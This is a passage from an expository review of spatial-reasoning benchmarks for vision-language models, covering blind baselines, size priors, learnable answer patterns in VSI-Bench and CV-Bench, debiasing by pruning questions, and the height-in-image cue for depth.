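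### Why widths are easier to guess than distances

The width of most kinds of object is easier to guess without the image than the distance between two objects, because it varies less. The log-normal model from the section on scoring gives a rough estimate of the difference. Under this model, always guessing the typical value gets 52% of answers within 25% of the true value if the log standard deviation σ is about 0.36, which means that two thirds of the true values are within a factor of 1.4 of the guess. A score of 21.6%, like the blind model's on direct distance, corresponds to a σ of about 0.93 and a factor of 2.5. These spreads are upper estimates, since the blind model may not have guessed the typical value well.

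The effect of the depth map fits the same explanation. The map adds information about the scene's geometry, and it raised SpatialRGPT-7B's scores on the lengths that have no typical value, from 35.1% to 41.2% for direct distance and from 59.0% to 65.6% for horizontal distance. The width score fell from 51.9% to 49.6%.

### Tape-measured objects

*Ill-Posed by Design* examines the sizes of objects in single photographs in more detail. Its larger image set has 3,494 frames from Objectron, a collection of video frames of nine kinds of object, such as bottles, chairs and shoes. Each frame has a 3D box and three questions, on height, width and depth, for a total of 10,482 questions. There are only 27 combinations of object and dimension, so a blind model that always gives the same answer to the same question needs only 27 numbers.

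The other set has 70 photographs of cluttered everyday scenes, which the researchers call in-the-wild images. They measured the objects with a tape, for 331 questions about roughly 99 objects between 0.8 and 245 cm in size. A person who had not helped collect the data also estimated every length from the photographs. The table gives the percentage of answers within 10% of the true length:

| | In-the-wild, with image | In-the-wild, no image | Objectron, with image | Objectron, no image |
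|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 39.3 | – | – | – |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | – | 36.9 | – | 32.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 30.8 | 24.8 | 43.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 30.8 | 20.8 | 38.9 | 22.5 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 20.9 | 19.0 | 30.3 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.8 | 12.7 | 23.9 | 22.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 13.6 | 14.0 | 18.1 | 19.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 12.7 | 10.2 | 18.5 | 21.7 |
| granite-vision-3.3-2B | 11.4 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 16.7 |

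On the in-the-wild set, no open-weight model given the image beat ChatGPT 5.5 without it. On Objectron, only the two largest Qwen models did, and blind ChatGPT still had a smaller average error than any open model, at 4.06 cm against 4.38 cm for the best one. On the in-the-wild set, the person with the photographs got only about eight more questions within 10% than blind ChatGPT, but had a smaller average error, at 6.5 cm against 9.5 cm.

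This result compares different models, so it partly measures how much more ChatGPT 5.5 knows about typical sizes. The researchers did not test it, or any other proprietary model, with the images. Comparing each open model's scores with and without the image gives better evidence of what the image adds. For Qwen3.5-397B, the image added 6 points on the in-the-wild set and 13 on Objectron. Asadi and colleagues divide the score without the image by the score with it, and found averages of 70–80% for four frontier models on six general and medical benchmarks. For Qwen3.5, the ratio is 81% on the in-the-wild set and about 70% on Objectron.

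### Altered photographs

The blind scores do not show how the models use a photograph when they have one, so the researchers altered the in-the-wild photographs and asked the same questions again. They used a segmentation model to find each object's outline and filled the parts they wanted to remove with grey. In the table, a change is "reliable" if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| What the model sees | What the change tests | Result |
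|---|---|---|
| Only the object | Whether the rest of the scene helps | Qwen3-VL-235B scored 33.0%, against 30.7% with the full photograph; Qwen3.5-397B scored 23.7%, against 30.4% |
| Only a different object | Whether it matters which object is visible | Reliably worse than with the right object for 8 of 12 models, by 20 points for Qwen3-VL-235B |
| Only a random rectangle of the same area | Whether the object's own pixels help | The right object was reliably better for 6 of 12 models |
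| The object and a ring of 50 pixels around it | Whether the immediate surroundings help | Reliably better than the object alone for 5 of 12 models, by 6.7 points at most |
| The object enlarged 1.4 times | Whether answers follow size in the picture | The typical answer did not change for any model |
| The object shrunk to 0.6 of its size | The same | Five models lost about 3 to 6 points, but only Gemma3-4B and LLaVA-OneVision consistently gave smaller answers |
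| The whole scene with straight lines bent, as by a distorting lens | Whether perspective helps | Reliably worse in both directions of bending for 1 of 12 models |

The test in which the image shows a different object from the one in the question shows that most of the models did use the picture. For example, the question might ask for the height of the kettle when only the cup is visible. Qwen3-VL-235B answered 11.1% of such questions to within 10% of the true value, compared with 20.8% with no image, so the visible object interfered with what the model could have recalled from the word "kettle". The model may have measured the visible object, or it may have recognized the object and recalled how large such things usually are.

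The results for objects shown without their surroundings suggest that at least some models rely on recognising the object. A kettle cut out on a grey background has no cup, counter or horizon to serve as a reference. Qwen3-VL-235B still did slightly better with cut-outs than with full photographs, so the scene contributed little or nothing to its accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B lost almost 7 points with the cut-outs, so it must have gained something from the surroundings.

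The zoom test is weaker evidence against the models than it may appear. Since h = fH/Z, an enlarged cut-out could result from a larger object, a nearer one or a longer lens. Nothing else in the picture distinguishes these, so a model is right to give the same answer. A few models wrongly changed their answers when the object shrank.

The researchers infer from the lens test that the models hardly use scene geometry. But the bending was moderate, moving points near the edge of the picture by about 15% relative to its centre. A model that compared the kettle with a cup next to it would lose little accuracy, because both would stretch by similar amounts. So the test is better at detecting reliance on converging lines than reliance on reference objects.

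The researchers also gave three of the smaller models extra training on Objectron and tested them on the in-the-wild photographs. Their scores rose by 11.6, 9.9 and 2.1 points, to between 17.6% and 23.5%. When the researchers repeated the altered-photograph tests, they found gains in the use of object identity, nearby context or remembered sizes, depending on the model. None of the models had started to use perspective. Higher scores after training on metric questions are not evidence that a model has learned to measure.

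### Models that did better without the picture

In the table of in-the-wild and Objectron results, LLaVA-v1.6 scored slightly higher without the image on both sets, as did Gemma3-4B and granite-vision on Objectron. In 2024, Wang, Ming and colleagues found a larger effect in *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* with their benchmark SpatialEval. It mostly uses synthetic maps, mazes and grids of animal pictures, with questions such as which animal is in the top-left square. They gave the models a written description that contained the full answer, with and without the picture. On the grids, LLaVA-1.6-34B scored 39.0% with the picture and 59.1% without it.

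The same model scored 34.8% when the picture was replaced with random noise instead of removed. The difference between no image and a meaningless one therefore also appears in a different model and task. In that experiment, LLaVA-1.6-34B did better with no image than with any image, even the correct one.

A reader could work out every answer in SpatialEval from the description, so the benchmark does not test size priors. It shows that a picture can distract a model from text it could otherwise use, so a small gap between ordinary and blind scores may not measure how much visual information a photograph contains. The strongest model of the time was much less affected, and GPT-4o scored 98.9% on the grids with both inputs.

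### When a prior is a fault

One could reasonably object that typical sizes are real information, and that a model that ignored them would estimate lengths less accurately. People use them too. Maltz and colleagues cite studies in which people's size estimates for familiar objects were indistinguishable whether they were looking at the object or had their eyes closed. By that standard, a model that does nearly as well without the image as one with it is behaving like a person.

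Statistics supports the objection up to a point. Suppose the photograph suggests a height H_image for a kettle, and kettles usually have height H_usual. If the errors are log-normal, the best estimate Ĥ is a weighted average of the logarithms:

ln Ĥ = w ln H_image + (1 − w) ln H_usual, where w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here σ is the spread of kettle heights and τ is the uncertainty of the estimate from the picture, both as log standard deviations. Suppose kettles are usually 0.25 m tall with σ = 0.2, and the estimate from the picture is 0.35 m. If the picture is poor evidence, with τ = 0.4, its weight w is 0.2 and the best estimate is 0.27 m, close to the usual height. If the picture is good evidence, with τ = 0.1, its weight is 0.8 and the best estimate is 0.33 m.

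An answer near the usual height is therefore not a mistake when the photograph reveals little about scale, but it is when the photograph clearly shows that the object is unusual and the model's answer hardly changes. People generally recognise unusual sizes at close range. Maltz and colleagues describe experiments in which people viewed oversized and undersized chairs in places such as a football field, a rooftop and a park. Within about 7 m, they correctly saw that the chairs were the wrong size, possibly by comparing them with familiar things nearby, such as blades of grass. Farther away, where the evidence about distance is weaker, the usual size of a chair began to influence their judgement. *Can People Infer Distance in a 2D Scene* reports a similar pattern from work by Haber and Levin, in which familiarity helped people judge objects 50 to 100 m away but not nearer ones.

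Few everyday photographs test whether a model would use recalled sizes even when the image clearly contradicts them, because most objects in them, such as kettles, are of ordinary size. The scores obtained without images in *Ill-Posed by Design* show that models could do well by recalling sizes, but not that they would do so despite contrary visual evidence. Tests with abnormal scenes address that question directly.

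*QuantiPhy*, the video benchmark of physical reasoning, tests whether models rely on prior knowledge when the text contradicts it. Each question gives one true quantity, such as the length of a car, and asks for another, such as its speed. The given length fixes how many metres one pixel represents, so doubling it should double the speed. When the researchers multiplied the given quantity by some factor, the models' answers tended to stay near real-world values. A model might reasonably suspect a typo if told that a car is 40 m long, but the question asked it to calculate from that number.

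Removing every question that a model can answer without the image would not fix a metric benchmark. Asadi and colleagues tried this on three benchmarks, deleting each question that any of three models had answered correctly that way, and only about a quarter of the questions remained. Some of the deletions must have been due to luck, since three models guessing independently would remove about half of a set of five-option questions. Applied to a benchmark of object sizes, the same filter would remove questions about objects of typical size, such as an ordinary kettle, and keep those about unusual ones. The benchmark would then understate how well a model that combines the image with a sensible prior does on everyday photographs.

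A typical size is also misleading if the model presents it as a measurement. A buyer might photograph a second-hand refrigerator to find out whether it will fit a 65 cm gap. If most refrigerators are 60 cm wide and this one is 70 cm, the typical width wrongly suggests that it will fit. *Ill-Posed by Design* warns that a VLM's estimate in centimetres "should not be treated as a measurement". Its own prompt asked for a single number in centimetres, and did not ask the model to say if that number was a recalled typical height.

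## Patterns in the test questions that a model can learn

A model can answer "How tall is the kettle?" in any benchmark from the usual height of kettles. It learns this size prior in pretraining, the initial training in which it picks up general knowledge. Other guesses work only within one benchmark because they rely on statistical shortcuts, which are regularities that come from how people built the test. For example, if the answer to most of a benchmark's counting questions is "2", a model trained on similar questions can answer "2" without counting.

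Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* and propose a way to measure how much a model could gain from regularities in a benchmark. Several of them had helped build the two spatial benchmarks with the worst results.

Some guesses could come from either source. The kettles in one of those benchmarks, VSI-Bench, average 23.8 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm. A model could have learned that length from the web or from other questions in the benchmark. Larger language models generally know more, so a score without images that rises with model size suggests the model is using general knowledge. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, an open-weight VLM. Its score without images rose with size on MMMU, a benchmark of knowledge-heavy questions about images, but stayed flat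 on VSI-Bench.

### Where the patterns come from

VSI-Bench, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 5,130 questions about 288 indoor videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories. The videos come from three collections of 3D room scans. Four of the benchmark's eight tasks require a numerical answer: the number of objects of one kind, the length of an object, the distance between two objects, or the size of the room. The other four are multiple-choice questions about relative distance, direction, routes and the order in which objects appear.

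For every task except routes, a program writes the questions from templates and the scans' annotations. SpatialRGPT-Bench, MSMU-Bench and other image benchmarks use the same method, and some use the same scans. Questions written this way reproduce regularities in the rooms and in the program's selection rules, whether the model is shown a video or a photograph.

A selection rule created a pattern in the counting questions. Yang and colleagues left out every kind of object that appears only once in a scene, so the smallest possible answer is 2, and few rooms contain many objects of one kind. According to *ReVSI*, the 2026 re-examination of VSI-Bench, 2 is the correct answer to 53% of the counting questions, and always answering 2 scores 62 out of 100. The nine points above 53 come from mean relative accuracy, which gives partial credit. When the true count is 3, an answer of 2 is 33% too low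 and scores 0.4, so partial credit would account for the nine points if about 22% of the correct answers are 3.

CV-Bench, which uses single images, has a similar problem. Brown and colleagues found that in its depth-order questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is closer in none of the 42 that include one. A model that has learned this pattern can answer most of those questions without the image.

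Bookcases usually stand against walls, behind other things, which explains part of the pattern. The rule for selecting pairs may strengthen it. *Cambrian-1* (2024), the paper that introduced CV-Bench, counts an object as closer only if its farthest corner is nearer to the camera than any corner of the other object, by a set margin. A pair that includes a bookcase on the far wall easily passes, because almost everything else is in front of the bookcase. A bookcase along a side wall often spans the same distances as the chair beside it, and that pair is then discarded.

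People inspected every question in CV-Bench, and reviewers of VSI-Bench answered its questions themselves and flagged any that seemed wrong. These checks catch bad labels, but they can't easily catch a pattern across questions, because each question in the pattern can be correct on its own.

The position of the correct option can also follow a pattern, as in the volume question from the section on scoring, where the third of five options is always correct. In tests from October 2026, the open-weight model Gemma4-31B scored 100% on this question without seeing the images by choosing the third option every time. Offering these options also raised the average score of 12 open-weight models by 39 points over free-form answers to the same question. The testers fixed the position deliberately to show the effect. In their ordinary multiple-choice tasks, they shuffled the options, so always choosing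 one position earned at most 51%.

Free-form questions have the same weakness if one answer is common. In those tests, three models given no images always answered "3" when asked how many floors of an object were visible, and were right 43% of the time.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

When Yang and colleagues released VSI-Bench, they ran a blind test in which GPT-4o averaged 34.0 with the videos and 14.5 without them. The drop offers only limited reassurance, because testing a model without further training measures what it can already answer without the videos, not what it could answer after training on similar questions.

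Brown and colleagues measure this by training a model on part of the test itself. Their procedure, the Test-set Stress-Test, has five steps:

1. Split the benchmark's questions at random into five parts, called folds.
2. Train a copy of Qwen2-7B, a language model that takes only text, on four of the folds. It receives the questions, any answer options and the correct answers, but no pictures.
3. Score the trained copy on the fifth fold, which it has not seen. A numerical answer earns its mean relative accuracy. A multiple-choice question earns the probability that the model gives to the correct option.
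4. Repeat until each fold has been the unseen one, then average the scores over all the questions.
5. Score the original Qwen2-7B on the same questions and subtract the result.

For example, the unseen fold might contain a question about the length of a 25 cm kettle. The trained copy was trained on questions about other kettles in the other folds, nearly all of them close to 24 cm long. If it answers 23.8 cm, its error is under 5% and it gets full marks. The subtraction in the last step removes the credit that the original model would have earned from general knowledge about kettles.

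The procedure takes about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on one GPU. The table shows the results for VSI-Bench, the general video benchmark VideoMME, and MMStar, a benchmark of questions chosen because they need the image.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, numerical questions | 24.0 | 46.0 | +21.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 |
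| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

An ordinary blind test can miss patterns that a model could learn from the questions. Before training, the model scored almost the same on MMStar and the multiple-choice half of VSI-Bench, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench, so only VSI-Bench had much for the model to learn.

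On MMMU, by contrast, training on the questions hardly helped, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, apparently from general knowledge. A benchmark can therefore be easy to answer without images even if its questions have few learnable patterns, and the reverse is also possible.

The gains in the table are approximate. Many of the untrained model's replies on CV-Bench began with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues scored these as random guesses. Counting them as wrong would raise the CV-Bench gain to 18.4 points, because the gain would then include the benefit of learning the answer format. Across repeated runs, the gain ranged from about 13 to 18 points. On MMMU, the gain is 5.4 points when measured by the share of correct answers instead of the probability of the correct option.

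Format may also matter for the numerical questions in VSI-Bench. A model might know roughly how long a radiator is but learn only from the training folds that the answer should be its longest dimension in centimetres. Some of the 21.9 points could come from general knowledge that training made easier to express.

### Which patterns a simple program finds

Brown and colleagues also used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are hand-chosen features, such as the object's name and the average size of such objects in the other folds, and it uses no images. It trains in seconds, and researchers can check which features it relied on.

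On VSI-Bench questions about object size, the forest scored 61.4, whereas always giving the most frequent size scores 29.9. One feature, the average logarithm of the size for that kind of object, accounted for 96.8% of the forest's total feature importance, so the forest had in effect learned a list of typical sizes from the test's own answers. *ReVSI* reports that GPT-5.2, a frontier model from late 2025, scored 64.6 on the same questions with the videos, only about three points higher.

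The list works for some objects much better than for others:

| Object in VSI-Bench | Average longest side | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 90.4 cm | 3.4 cm |
| Kettle | 23.8 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Bed | 216.1 cm | 17.2 cm |
| Ceiling light | 71.8 cm | 55.8 cm |
| Radiator | 146.3 cm | 110.4 cm |

A model can answer a question about a dishwasher's size by giving the average size of dishwashers, so a correct answer is little evidence that it can measure. This shortcut is harder to use for radiators.

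On CV-Bench the forest answered 56.1% of the questions correctly, where random guessing would average 41.8%. *Cambrian-1* reports seven experimental VLMs that, with the images, scored between 53.6% and 60.4% on the two halves of CV-Bench. The forest had the advantage of learning from the answers to the other folds, but its result shows that a score in that range is weak evidence of visual ability.

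Splitting the questions at random can exaggerate the patterns, because a model may be trained on some questions about a room and tested on others about the same room. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room in the same fold, the forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8, mostly because of the questions on order of appearance. The patterns in counting and object size remained, and the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

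In *Beyond 3D VQAs*, Yeh, Qian and colleagues (2026) exploited patterns in VSI-Bench's answers without training a model. They averaged the object and room sizes in those answers and put the averages in the prompt of LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, an open-weight video model. The model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.64 on object size and from 0.24 to 0.38 on room size.

On the distance between two objects, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.61, compared with 0.49 for VLM-3R, a model specially trained on spatial questions. Yeh and colleagues take the increase as evidence that a model can solve much of the benchmark from its averages. That is convincing for sizes, but the distance result is harder to interpret, because a model can't work out how far a sofa is from the television from the sofa's average length. The averages may have helped mainly by keeping the answers to a realistic order of magnitude, which the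 initial score of 0.14 suggests they lacked.

### Training on similar questions

Nobody needs the test answers to learn these patterns. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using rooms from the same three collections that are not in the test, and trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them. They tested it on VSI-Bench before and after, with and without the videos:

| LLaVA-Video-7B | With video | Without video | Difference |
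|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 |

After training, the model's score with the video rose from 36.7 to 57.1. Its score without the video rose by nearly as much and ended above 36.7, so the improvement with the video doesn't by itself show that the model became much better at judging space.

A model with the video may measure a bed whose length it could also have guessed, so the 18.8 points do not measure how much of the 20.4 came from shortcuts.

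### Whether a given model uses the patterns

The Test-set Stress-Test shows that a text-only model could predict many of the answers after training on others. It does not show that GPT-4o, or any other model on a leaderboard, got its answers that way. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the test as an audit of the data, not of a model.

The argument that models can learn patterns in test questions began with text benchmarks. In natural language inference, a model reads a sentence such as "A man is sitting in a dim restaurant" and decides whether a second sentence, such as "He is eating food", must be true, must be false, or could be either. Researchers found that a model could often guess the answer from the second sentence alone. Certain words, including "sleeping", appeared more often in sentences that contradicted the first one.

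Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models given both sentences relied on clues in the second. RoBERTa got 70% right with the second sentence alone and 91% with both. They then took examples that simple models could guess and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct answer changed. A model relying on the clues would have kept its old answer, but RoBERTa, given both sentences, gave the new correct answer about 75% of the time, though only 42% in one of the eight groups of rewritten examples.

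Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, ran a broader test on ten datasets, two of which combine text with images. They replaced one part of the input, such as the first sentence, with the same part of another random example, and counted how often the model changed its answer. How much models relied on clues in one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. When GPT-3 received more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose but it responded less to the swapped input, so higher accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model is using more of its input.

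So the objection is correct about what the audit alone can establish, but how well it defends a particular VLM depends on what that model trained on. For VSI-Bench, the table above suggests that the audit does not exaggerate by using real test answers. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 44.7 without the video after training on questions about other rooms, and Qwen2-7B scored 42.7 after training on the test's own answers. The models and scoring details differ, but training on similar questions seems to have been about as useful as training on the answers.

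*ReVSI* has direct evidence about several models, including VST-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with additional training on spatial questions. On VSI-Bench's counting questions, VST-7B scored 72.0 and the original model 36.8. The improvement disappeared on *ReVSI*'s rebuilt counting questions, where "2" is a less common answer: VST-7B scored 35.4 and the original 36.9. The rebuilt questions also have corrected labels, so the loss could partly come from VST-7B having learned the old benchmark's errors.

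*ReVSI* removed every frame that showed the object to be counted, which made the correct answer zero. People always answered zero. GPT-5.2 did so 74.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 62.3%. The six models with special spatial training did so between 0% and 8.1% of the time. When the video was black, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered zero on 99.8% of the questions and VST-7B on 0.4%.

These models had trained on questions in which the count was rarely or never zero, so they may have learned to assume that the object is always present. The benchmark's questions follow the same pattern, and the models gave nonzero counts even when the video was black. General-purpose models can make the same error. InternVL3.5-38B, which had no special spatial training in this comparison, consistently answered "2" for a black video. The paper suggests that its training data may have included questions from the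 benchmark or that it may have trouble perceiving the scene.

For models like VST-7B, then, a real part of the score comes from the patterns the audit found. The audit gives much less reason to distrust GPT-5.2's score, because that model usually noticed that the objects were missing. Training on the kind of questions VSI-Bench asks can also lower scores on other benchmarks. Yeh and colleagues found that two models trained this way gained 14.2% and 12.7% on VSI-Bench, while such models lost up to 7.7% on three other spatial benchmarks. A later section covers the failure to transfer outdoors.

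### Removing the questions that are easiest to guess

The audit scores each question, so a benchmark builder can find the ones that are easiest to answer without the picture. Brown and colleagues suggest rewriting these questions, varying the answers, or removing them. Their removal method, Iterative Bias Pruning, deletes the highest-scoring questions in batches and repeats the audit after each batch, because each deletion changes the patterns. For example, removing most of the counting questions whose answer is "2" might make "3" the best guess.

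The released set, VSI-Bench-Debiased, came from separate hand-written filters for each kind of question, not from this algorithm. One filter removes objects whose size is close to the average for their kind, and others remove questions with very frequent answers. The filters deleted 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

| Trained LLaVA-Video-7B | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
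| VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Both scores fell, but the score without video fell more. Because each score is an average over questions, the model's scores on the deleted questions can be calculated from these figures. They were about 64 with the video and 56 without it. The video added almost nine points even on those questions.

Deleting half of a benchmark could change the scores for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, so Brown and colleagues also deleted 54% of the questions at random, ten times. The average difference between the scores with and without video stayed at 12.4, so the increase to 16.7 depends on which questions they removed. The difference grew more for Cambrian-S, a video model with spatial training, from 19.2 to 26.0. For four of the other five models, the difference changed by less than one point. These models had lower scores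 without video to begin with, so those scores had less room to fall.

The automatic algorithm did less well, increasing the difference for LLaVA-Video-7B to between 14.1 and 14.7 at the same 54% removal rate. A run that removed only 1,000 questions, without balancing the question types, did not increase the difference. On MMMU, removing the 100 most suspicious questions had no more effect than removing 100 at random, as one would expect from a benchmark with few learnable patterns.

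Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced set may contain new patterns, because they did not repeat the audit on it, and that many answers are still guessable, as a blind score of 32.0 shows. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones, whose share of the benchmark rose from 4% to 9%. They therefore recommend using the set alongside VSI-Bench, not in its place.

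The choice of auditing program also matters, because the language model and the random forest picked largely different questions. Of the 200 questions that the language model ranked highest, 68 were among the forest's top 1,000, compared with about 39 expected by chance. A low score doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a stronger program might find more, and no text-only program can find a shortcut in the picture itself.

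The filter on object size keeps mostly objects of unusual size, which a model that answers from typical sizes tends to get wrong. As the previous section explained, this also penalizes sensible use of a size prior, so not all of the drop from 57.1 to 48.7 comes from removing undeserved marks.

Developers of new models now cite scores on VSI-Bench-Debiased as evidence that their gains are genuine. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models scored only 6.3 points lower there than on the original benchmark, falling from 62.7 and 63.3 to 56.4 and 57.0, and interprets this as robust spatial understanding. It adds that the lower scores still exceed those of the best proprietary models on the original benchmark. Neither point is conclusive without a blind score for the same models on the same questions, because the two models had special spatial training and the proprietary models may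 not have had it.

*SpatialDuet* led Cambrian-S-3B by 6.9 points on the full test and by about as much on 1,160 of the questions left after the deletions. Its lead therefore did not depend on the deleted questions, though both systems could still use whatever patterns remain.

Rebuilding the questions takes more work than the alternative, and it can also introduce new patterns. *ReVSI* restored some objects that appear only once and added questions that count two kinds of object together. It also dropped beds and toilets from the size questions because their lengths hardly vary. Always giving the most frequent answer now scores 52.2 on counting instead of 62.1, and 17.4 on object size instead of 29.9. But for distances between objects, the same strategy scores 40.1, up from 32.0. *ReVSI* removed distances under one metre because a model can often judge them from a single frame. The remaining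 distances are closer together in relative terms, so a constant guess scores higher under mean relative accuracy.

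## Height in the picture used as a substitute for distance

In most photographs, the farther of two objects is also higher in the frame, so a model can answer most depth-order questions correctly by always treating the higher object as the farther one. Blind tests and audits of the question text can't detect this shortcut, because neither uses the picture.

### Where the cue comes from

Suppose a level camera with focal length f stands at height c above a flat floor. By the pinhole relation, a point on the floor at distance Z appears below the horizon by

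y = fc / Z

With a focal length f of 1,000 pixels and a camera height c of 1.6 m, a floor point 5 m away lies 320 pixels below the horizon and one 10 m away lies 160 pixels below it. The farther point is closer to the horizon, so it is higher in the picture. The vertical order of two floor points doesn't depend on f or c, so "higher means farther" is correct on a bare floor.

The distance in metres to a point on the floor is Z = fc / y, where f is the focal length in pixels, c is the camera height in metres and y is the number of pixels between the point and the horizon. With a focal length of 1000 pixels, a point 320 pixels below the horizon is 5 m away if the camera is 1.6 m above the floor, but 2.5 m away if the camera is at 0.8 m.

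For a point at height h above the floor, the offset becomes f(c − h) / Z, and the rule can fail. A cup on a shelf 1.2 m high and 2 m away appears 200 pixels below the horizon, while the foot of a refrigerator 4 m away appears 400 pixels below it, so the cup is nearer but higher in the picture. The top box of a stack is also higher in the picture than the bottom one, though both are at the same distance. The rule reverses for points above the lens. If two lamps hang at 2.6 m, the one 2 m away appears 500 pixels above the horizon and the one 5 m away appears 200 pixels above it. People adjust for this, at least in part. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) reviews work by Epstein in which people who saw objects against a ceiling-like background judged the lower ones to be farther away.

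Depth-estimation networks used height in the picture as a cue for distance before today's VLMs existed. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into street photographs and recorded the distances estimated by MonoDepth, a network trained on driving images. When they moved a car up the road in the picture without shrinking it, the estimated distance grew roughly as it should. When they shrank the car but kept its point of contact with the road in place, the estimate did not change. MonoDepth could infer distance from height because its training pictures came from a camera fixed to a car. When the camera pitched up or down, the network corrected only partly, so its estimated distances to obstacles shifted.

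### Questions that agree with the rule and questions that contradict it

Min and colleagues sorted the depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench and CV-Bench by comparing the heights of the two objects' centres in the image. A question is consistent with the rule that higher means farther if the farther object is higher, and a counter-example if the farther object is lower. They set aside as ambiguous any pair whose centres differ by less than 5% of the image height.

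In EmbSpatial-Bench, 80.9% of the depth questions are consistent and 10.7% are counter-examples. In CV-Bench, 60.5% are consistent, 10.8% are counter-examples, and the rest are ambiguous. A program could do well on such a set without judging depth. Dan (2026) calculated in *CueClash* that always choosing the object whose box reaches lower in the frame answers 85.3% of CV-Bench's depth questions correctly. Of the three small models that Min and colleagues started from, two scored about 70% and the best scored 84.5%.

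Even on a flat floor, the rule can fail when objects are compared by their centres instead of their feet. With the same camera as before, a refrigerator 1.8 m tall and 3 m away has its centre 233 pixels below the horizon, and a stool 0.5 m tall and 4 m away has its centre 338 pixels below. The stool is farther away but its centre is lower in the picture, although the feet of the two objects follow the rule.

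The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each group. RoboRefer is a robotics model built on NVILA-Lite-2B and trained on more than 20 million spatial questions, some with depth images.

| Model | EmbSpatial-Bench, consistent | EmbSpatial-Bench, counter-example | CV-Bench, consistent | CV-Bench, counter-example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 | 27.1 | 74.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 | 32.6 | 75.5 | 55.4 |
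| Molmo-7B | 63.5 | 34.9 | 93.1 | 75.4 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0 | 59.7 | 98.9 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 | 41.7 | 98.1 | 90.8 |

Every model did better on the consistent items than on the counter-examples. Qwen3-VL-235B was nearly perfect on CV-Bench but lost 31.6 points on the counter-examples in EmbSpatial-Bench, where the depth questions have four options and guessing gets about 25% right. NVILA-Lite-2B got 40.0% of the CV-Bench counter-examples right, below the 50% expected from guessing between two objects.

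A gap between the groups does not prove that a model uses the rule, because counter-examples in photographs often involve things on shelves, on walls or in clutter, which may be harder to judge for other reasons. The groups are also small. The CV-Bench percentages for Qwen3-VL-235B correspond to 7 mistakes among 363 consistent items and 6 among 65 counter-examples.

### SpatialTunnel

To separate height from depth, Min and colleagues rendered scenes inside a corridor 2 m wide and 2 m high, with the camera looking along its axis. Objects can sit on the floor, walls or ceiling. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point on the floor 4 m away would appear 250 pixels below the centre of the picture, and a point on the ceiling at the same distance would appear 250 pixels above it.

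Each scene has two objects at fixed depths, one nearer than the other. The researchers moved each object independently through 16 positions around the corridor, which gives 256 arrangements with the same depth order. They rendered each arrangement 12 times, varying the shapes, colours, sizes and lighting, for a total of 3,072 images.

Every image comes with four yes-or-no questions, which ask whether one object is closer to or farther from the camera than the other, in both orders. The correct answer is "yes" to two of them, so a model that always says yes scores 0.5. The score depends on the model's confidence. If ℓ_Yes and ℓ_No are the raw scores that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its reply, the probability of "Yes" is

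p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ_Yes − ℓ_No))

The model scores p if the correct answer is yes and 1 − p if it is no. For example, a difference of 2 in favour of "Yes" gives p = 0.88, for a score of 0.88 or 0.12.

| Model | All items | Consistent | Counter-example | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.570 | 0.776 | 0.360 | 0.416 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.528 | 0.565 | 0.487 | 0.078 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.908 | 0.948 | 0.880 | 0.068 |
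| RoboRefer-2B | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.770 | 0.046 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.488 | 0.504 | 0.471 | 0.033 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives the clearest evidence of the shortcut. It scored 0.360 on the counter-examples, well below chance, so it was choosing the wrong object because of where the objects were in the picture. The corridor has no shelves or clutter that could explain this. NVILA-Lite-2B had the smallest gap, but only because it scored near chance on both groups. Qwen3-VL-235B and RoboRefer combined a small gap with a high score.

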